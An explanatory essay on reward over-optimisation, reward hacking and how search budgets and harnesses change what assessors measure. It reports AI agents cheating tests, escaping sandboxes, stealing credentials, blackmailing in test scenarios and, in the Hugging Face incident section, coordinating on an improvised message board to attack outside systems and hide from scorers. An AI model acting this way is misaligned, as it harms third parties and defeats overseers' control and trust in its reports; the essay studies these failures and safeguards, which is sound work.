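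### Where the true score peaks

Measuring that fall requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and called its score the gold score. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

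They plotted it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Both start at zero, the original model's average. In the best-of-$n$ formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and the earlier KL formula to convert $n$ into $d$, best-of-$n$ gives these results:

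| Samples, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The true score peaks at about 147 samples. The peak is fairly flat, so 16 samples give 90% of the possible gain. Losing the whole gain would take 24 million samples, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and its predictions agreed with later tests up to $n$ = 60,000.

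The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-$n$ curve. It returns to zero at 2.7 times the peak's value of $d$, compared with exactly twice for best-of-$n$. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence to produce the same improvement or deterioration. A given KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

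Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could optimise against them for longer. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop being useful. They didn't expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate the scorer, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what human judges choose and what they want, because the gold model's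 score is the true value by definition.

### What later work adds

Some newer methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, with GPT-4 judging quality, the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not fix over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

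How the peak depends on the amount of preference data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit. In their model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

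$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Either quantity can determine this limit. Once $K$ reaches the logarithm of the amount of data, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit, and ten times as much data allows only about 2.3 more nats of useful movement. If we ignore constants, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this, again using a model in place of people. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the best gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach. As they increased the data over that same range, this peak closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$.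 A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and was slightly better than the square root of the logarithm when the preference labels were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish severely, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The theory predicts that true quality levels off rather than falls, because its proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, and selecting on that can't lower the expected true reward. A real reward model may be far too confident about answers that the comparisons provide little evidence about, which would explain why true quality falls in practice.

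### Errors that stay in the weights

How long an error in the criterion lasts depends on which level of optimisation exploits it. For example, a test suite might accept any program that exits before the tests run, and a model might write such a program once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the scorer always ranks these programs highest, best-of-16 will return one in only 1.6% of searches. When the developers repair the test suite or turn off the search, the rate goes back to 0.1%.

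Reinforcement learning against the same test suite would make the cheat more likely each time it was rewarded. After enough training, the model might cheat in almost every answer. Repairing the tests would then stop the cheat from working, but the model would still tend to try it, including when working on other people's software. The error of a learned optimiser with a wrong inner objective would also be stored in the model's weights.

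Errors from deployment search also get into the weights if developers train on the results. Suppose they fine-tune the model on the programs that best-of-16 returned, and the new model reproduces the 1.6% cheating rate. A second round of search and fine-tuning would raise the rate to about 23%. After a third, the model would cheat in about 98% of single attempts, without any search.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that reward hacking learned in training carried over to kinds of task the models had not trained on. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat in programming environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the general effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass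 only by cheating, and they included hints in the prompt about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then tested these models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across the full set of tests, while models that never learned to cheat did not. The experiment shows what may follow from reward hacking, but because the researchers gave hints, it doesn't measure how often models discover it by themselves.

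The effect also depended on how the training prompt described the cheating. When the prompt presented it as acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. This may be because training strengthens different computations when the prompt permits the cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

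They also tried to teach the same attitude in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against their 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about a behaviour are evidently a poor guide to how learning that behaviour will change it.

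In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models, on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, even after describing the infrastructure as real. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

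Unlike the models in the earlier studies, this one appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward to gain from misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, research sabotage or interest in reward beyond the current episode. The model's written reasoning often expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader. This supports Christiano's view that enough training can make reward itself a goal, at least for a pretrained model in environments where cheating pays. The model was already dangerous, yet it apparently lacked an objective that extends beyond the episode, which is the least supported of the conditions for deceptive alignment.

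### When the score depends on what counts as success

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate answers with exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

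| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Every row uses the same runs of the model. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

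### A blind spot that more search doesn't remove

The Go program KataGo is a rare case where training and search can be compared on the same error. It works much like AlphaZero and is the strongest open-source Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of games against it when it ran at superhuman settings. The programs did not play Go well in general. Their main strategy, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones that it wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. Human experts can learn the attack and use it without a computer, and it also works on other superhuman Go programs.

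Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun using positions that occur in the attack as starting points for a small share of the self-play games. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker trained against KataGo and KataGo then trained against the attacker. The third was a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, built to test whether the architecture was to blame. It also lost to cyclic attacks. The table shows results for the first two defences at different amounts of search, measured in visits per move. KataGo is already superhuman with about 64 visits.

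| KataGo's defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
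| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

Attackers generally won less often as KataGo searched more, and the non-cyclic attack lost much of its strength. But an attacker still won 56% of games against a program that searched a thousand times as much as it needs to for superhuman play. Search could usually recover Leela's forgotten moves because only the prior was wrong. KataGo, however, apparently misjudges whether cyclic groups are safe, so its search relies on the same misjudgement at every position it evaluates.

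The defences taught KataGo to beat the attacks it trained on, but they didn't teach it the general idea that a ring of stones can be in danger, which amateurs learn easily. Attackers could defeat it again by slightly changing the shape of the ring. New attacks also took little compute. The attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot. The experiments rule out the convolutional architecture as the sole cause, but they don't directly test the self-play explanation.

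An attacker that searches for a program's mistakes is much more likely to find and exploit them than an ordinary opponent is. The average strength of the Go program KataGo was therefore a poor guide to its performance against such an attacker.

### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to improve the criterion. Developers can repair faulty tests, remove environments that reward cheating, or collect more preference data. When Jose and Stastny used a version of their environment without the loopholes, the model didn't learn to cheat. However, Anthropic says in its assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. The other remedies leave the criterion's errors in place and limit how far selection can exploit them.

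#### KL penalties and early stopping

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the model's KL divergence from the original model. A larger penalty limits how much the model can exploit the scorer, but also how much it can improve. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. At a given KL divergence, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

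Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. In the earlier distribution, the original model makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that raises this rate to 1% gains at least 10 in average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead makes errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains at least as much with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The true value stays the same in both cases. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, making errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies like the first two exist for any heavy-tailed reward, but they don't claim that training would usually find them.

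Limiting the reward to a fixed range closes this loophole but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. If its developers limit the reward this way, the program is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Early stopping avoids the decline only if developers know where the peak is. The proxy score keeps rising past it, so they need a separate measure of quality, such as regular ratings by people. Those ratings cost money, but developers needn't locate the peak exactly if the curve is as flat as in the best-of-$n$ example. They can also use new human judgements to retrain the reward model during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final score under reinforcement learning. This assumes that the distances add up and that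 each new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which they did not test.

#### Pessimistic selection

A pessimistic scorer lowers an answer's rating when that rating is uncertain. One way to do this is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If three models rate one answer 6, 6 and 6, and another 10, 10 and 1, the second answer has the higher average but the first has the higher minimum. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimism or groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, though the title of one says that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Running several models takes more compute, and the method penalises answers that are unusual but excellent. It also doesn't correct errors that all the models share, which are likely if they were trained on the same data.

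#### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser limits how strongly a system selects for a high proxy score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents it as an alternative to systems that maximise a goal and ignore everything the goal leaves out, such as a trading program that makes money by causing a market crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by proxy score, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the maximum.

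A quantiliser can make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a disastrous action has a one in a million chance there and $q$ is 1%, the quantiliser will take it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. This bound holds however badly the proxy overrates the action, and whether the proxy's errors have heavy or light tails.

Best-of-$n$ has the same guarantee, with $n$ in place of $1/q$. Among all methods with this guarantee, sampling from the top $1/n$ of answers gives the highest average proxy score. The guarantee weakens as $n$ grows, so a very large best-of-$n$ search is close to plain maximisation.

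Quantilising reduces performance. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that users can choose a smaller fraction for better results at more risk, or a larger one for less risk but worse results. The method also depends on its base distribution. If harmful actions are common there, limiting them to 100 times their base frequency gives no protection, and if excellent actions are almost absent, the quantiliser will rarely find one.

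Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. An agent that makes ten decisions and picks each from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Applying the limit to complete plans avoids this, but the base distribution must then contain good plans, and the system has to generate roughly $1/q$ plans to find one in the top fraction $q$.

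## What the three levels mean for assessing risk

A guarantee like the quantiliser's applies to a search of known size. People who assess a trained model rarely know how large a search it will later be used in, because users can run the same weights with a bigger search budget or a different harness. A test result applies to one combination of weights, harness and budget, and sets no upper limit on what another combination can do.

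### The same weights with a larger budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. Epoch tested five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It solved two (3%).

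Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and changing the agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

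Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the benchmark's spending cap would have stopped all of them. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra spending and how much from the software changes. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run, and solved five problems instead of two. That is a poor return for most purposes, but someone who wants to know whether a model could ever produce a particular dangerous result needs to count all five, including the three that the official score leaves out.

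Astra may be able to solve more than five of the problems, because most of the others had only two to five attempts. If it had a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three attempts in a row about half the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

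Announcements of solved problems have the opposite weakness, because they show that some system can solve a problem but not how often or at what price. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in the benchmark paper *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that companies often don't disclose how many problems they tried, how many attempts they made or what these cost. Testing models on a fixed budget allows a fair comparison between them, but doesn't show how far any of them could go without that limit.

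More attempts don't help indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* examined 32 runs of GPT-5 on an earlier set of mathematics problems and concluded that 100 more runs would not uncover many new solutions. Even when Epoch pooled runs from many models and harnesses, the share of problems solved by at least one run seemed likely to level off below 70%. An assessor can reasonably estimate this ceiling with that many runs per problem, but not with two or three, and the estimate applies only to the models and harnesses in the pool.

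### The same weights in another harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

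| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

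TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so a larger search budget doesn't explain the gap, and a limit on spending wouldn't have revealed it. The harnesses differ in what the model can retain, and a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to use more tokens to redo it.

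OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its report *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. When Astra came out, many news reports still compared its score of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own coverage did so.

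ARC Prize regards both harnesses as legitimate. The Standard one compares models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a risk assessment, the relevant harness is the strongest one that a user or attacker could realistically obtain. Which one is strongest has to be measured, since extra software doesn't always help. In an earlier mathematics benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom mention, neither their agent software nor their offline library of papers improved accuracy over a basic agent.

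ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze-like game, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols. In other games it wrote its own search algorithms and planners. The trained network wrote the search used at deployment, including its criterion, so an assessor who listed only the harness's search procedures would have missed it.

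### Rare behaviour over many runs

A test can also miss behaviour because it is rare. If a model does something harmful in 1 run out of 10,000, and the runs are independent, the formula for best-of-$n$ sampling gives a 63% chance of at least one case in 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of catching the behaviour. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 runs with no cases. If a test of 1,000 runs finds no cases, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 30 cases in 10,000 runs.

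If the scorer ranks harmful answers highest, search makes them more common, as with the programs that cheated a faulty test suite. If 1 in 10,000 of a model's answers is harmful, a search over 100 answers would return a harmful one about 1% of the time. A scorer that ranks harmful answers lowest would remove them almost entirely. The model is the same in both cases, so the rate of harm in its single answers doesn't show whether search will make the system safer or more dangerous.

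This kind of filtering works for text that has no effect until somebody uses it, but an agent has effects while it runs. If a harness starts 100 agents and keeps the best result, discarding the other 99 results doesn't undo what those agents did. In Demski's terms, the harness selects among runs, but each run is a controller that has already taken its one path.

The 63% figure assumes that every run carries the same small risk. Suppose instead that the behaviour occurs in only one of 100 kinds of task, and in 1% of runs of that kind. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but tests that leave out that kind of task will never reveal the problem. A customer who uses the model only for that kind of task would see about 100 cases in 10,000 runs.

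Runs may also influence one another. If one agent finds a forbidden shortcut and leaves a message about it where the others can read it, the number of agents that use the shortcut depends on how many find the message and how they respond. The formula still gives the chance of a first discovery, but it doesn't help predict what happens next.

### Whether learning or searching is safer

Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisation have very different safety properties. With enough computation, a direct optimiser such as a tree search can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on the criterion it optimises. An amortised system is limited by how far its network generalises from the training data, and current networks don't generalise arbitrarily far. If harmful behaviour is very unlikely under the training data, a larger and better-trained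 network should reproduce that low probability more accurately. On this view, extra training compute makes the system safer, and the main danger is that the network gives harmful behaviour a higher probability than the data supports.

One critic replied that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution, so the description doesn't make a system benign. Describing a system this way recasts the safety problem as a data problem, which is no easier to solve because nobody has a dataset showing how a system far more capable than people ought to behave. The critic also expected developers to find ways to make models optimise more directly, since that is part of what would make them useful.

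Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, are more hopeful about prediction than this critic, but they don't treat it as safe by default. They think people could get powerful and safe help from a predictive model by choosing carefully what it predicts, and that such models pose the easiest inner alignment problem they know of. However, if all we know about a model is that it learned from a prediction task, it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. Even a model that only predicts can produce dangerous outputs if it predicts a dangerous agent, and they are especially worried about models that predict the outputs of other AI systems.

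Reinforcement learning further weakens Millidge's argument, because the model's training data is its own attempts. The reward seeker in the previous section ran no external search, yet it attacked outside infrastructure in simulated tests. It arguably stayed close to its training data, but that data included a lot of successful cheating.

Direct search doesn't always move far from behaviour that people have already examined. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it already is under the model, whereas long reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. But a search that builds on partial progress can reach much more unusual results. So how far a process can move from examined behaviour probably matters more than whether it is direct or amortised.

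A different proposal is to train a weaker network and keep as much of the search as possible outside it. Developers could then read the criterion the search uses, inspect the candidates it rejects, and reduce its budget or switch it off. Jones's results suggest that search can replace a good deal of training, at least in the board game Hex.

External search also makes the system more capable, which is a drawback because anyone with the weights can raise the search budget that the developer set. The search may also not stay within the developer's harness, since developers often train models on its results, as in the AlphaZero loop, and a capable model can write its own search. Access to the search's scoring criterion helps much less when the scorer is a learned reward model. External search therefore seems easier to control while the developer runs the harness, but loses much of that advantage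 once other people can run the model themselves.

### What caused the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI's usual product safeguards were not running.

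*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a message board that the agents had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. An internal research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the records for much of the analysis, and they warn that these agents made mistakes.

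#### Training

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them for routes they were not supposed to use. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, while the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of legitimate training in which agents learned to work together.

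The explanation fits how policy gradients work, but the evidence is only correlational. To show that particular rewards caused the behaviour, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with the faulty tasks repaired and compare the two models. OpenAI claims only that the reinforcement may have contributed. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm that it did, because their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine that question after such incidents and says a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

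#### Learned dispositions

The agents' behaviour depended heavily on their situation. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Once the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it, although others refused because they considered it unethical. No single number for the model's "tendency to attack" would describe both an agent working alone on a solvable task and one reading messages from hundreds of others.

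The 95% and 5% shares also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched and how long they ran, so they don't show that the internal model was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI describes attempts to find solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents already had the answers but believed the scorer would reject them because the agents hadn't used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the agents were pursuing a criterion that existed only in their beliefs about the test, and the attack could not have raised their scores.

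This resembles the reward seeker's behaviour and is good evidence of a learned disposition to satisfy a grader. It doesn't show that the weights contain a search with one fixed inner objective. It's also weak evidence for deceptive alignment, since most of the agents' attempts at concealment targeted the automated scorer rather than people.

#### Number of agents and budget

OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, to measure the most the models could do. The chance that an agent took part in the attack could rise with its reasoning budget and the difficulty of its task. Running tens of thousands of agents also made it much more likely that at least one would find a way to communicate. But the number of agents alone doesn't explain why most of those that read about the attack then joined it.

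The message board also meant that an agent's progress no longer depended only on its own budget. Agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and continued from where others had stopped. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the group information. In effect, the agents had created a search that kept partial progress, and nobody at OpenAI had designed it or set its budget. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

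In later experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, a production harness and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The harness and prompt were changed together, so it is unclear which was responsible. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when there are many agents. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.01% per run, 10,000 independent runs would still have a 63% chance of at least one compromise.

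The incident seems to have needed a persistent model, impossible tasks and a way for agents to communicate. Removing any one of these might have prevented most of it, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame into percentages. The reports support the claim that all three levels contributed, but only controlled comparisons could show how much difference a change at each level would have made.

### Safeguards at each level

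The most direct safeguards in training are better data and better rewards. Impossible tasks are especially harmful in reinforcement learning because no honest attempt can succeed. If one attempt in a group earns the reward by cheating, that attempt gets all the positive reinforcement under the group comparison DeepSeek used. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task has a legitimate solution.

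OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An honest attempt can then earn reward. These graders also create a new proxy, since a model could learn to call a task broken when it is only hard. Developers would need to include difficult but solvable tasks to check for that.

Assessors can study learned dispositions through interpretability and through tests under changed conditions. Interpretability could in principle find abilities that ordinary tests miss, such as the solutions that Leela's last layers override. But the detailed accounts so far come from small networks and narrow tasks, so most evidence about large language models has to come from their behaviour. The incident suggests varying whether the task is possible, whether other agents send messages, how strict the harness is and how long the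 agent may work. An assessor learns more from differences between these conditions than from an average over all of them. Such tests can still fail if a model recognises them and behaves differently, as a deceptively aligned one would.

At deployment, developers can limit budgets and audit scorers. They should limit the budget of each run and the combined budget of all runs that can share information. Isolating runs makes the individual limits meaningful, which is why the failure of isolation at OpenAI was so important.

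FrontierMath Erdős provides a good model for a scorer. The agent works in one container, and a checker in another receives only the proof. The checker checks that the proof is of the right statement and adds no assumptions, then verifies it from scratch with a clean copy of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom list what people still have to trust, namely the core of Lean, the checker and its sandbox. No one can audit an essay reward model this thoroughly. People can instead examine the outputs it scores highest, since overrated answers tend to be concentrated there.

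Monitoring can catch what the other safeguards miss. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and a different incident might be harder to recognise.

Safeguards in a harness protect only the runs that use it. OpenAI's production safeguards were absent from the evaluation partly because developers need to remove such restrictions to find out how capable a model is. An agent is also most likely to cause harm when it has a large budget and few restrictions, so a test of this kind needs stronger isolation than the finished product does.

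### What a safety rule needs to specify

OpenAI's rules since the incident apply both before and after release. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, they require monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. For Astra-class models, they also require it in every other use with tools. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

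Under these rules, the amount of monitoring depends on how capable the model is and whether it has tools. That is sensible, but a capability threshold is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so the same weights could fall on either side of a threshold on that benchmark. A usable threshold would have to specify the harness, the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts and whether the runs can communicate. ARC Prize has taken a step in this direction by publishing clearly labelled results from both of its harnesses.
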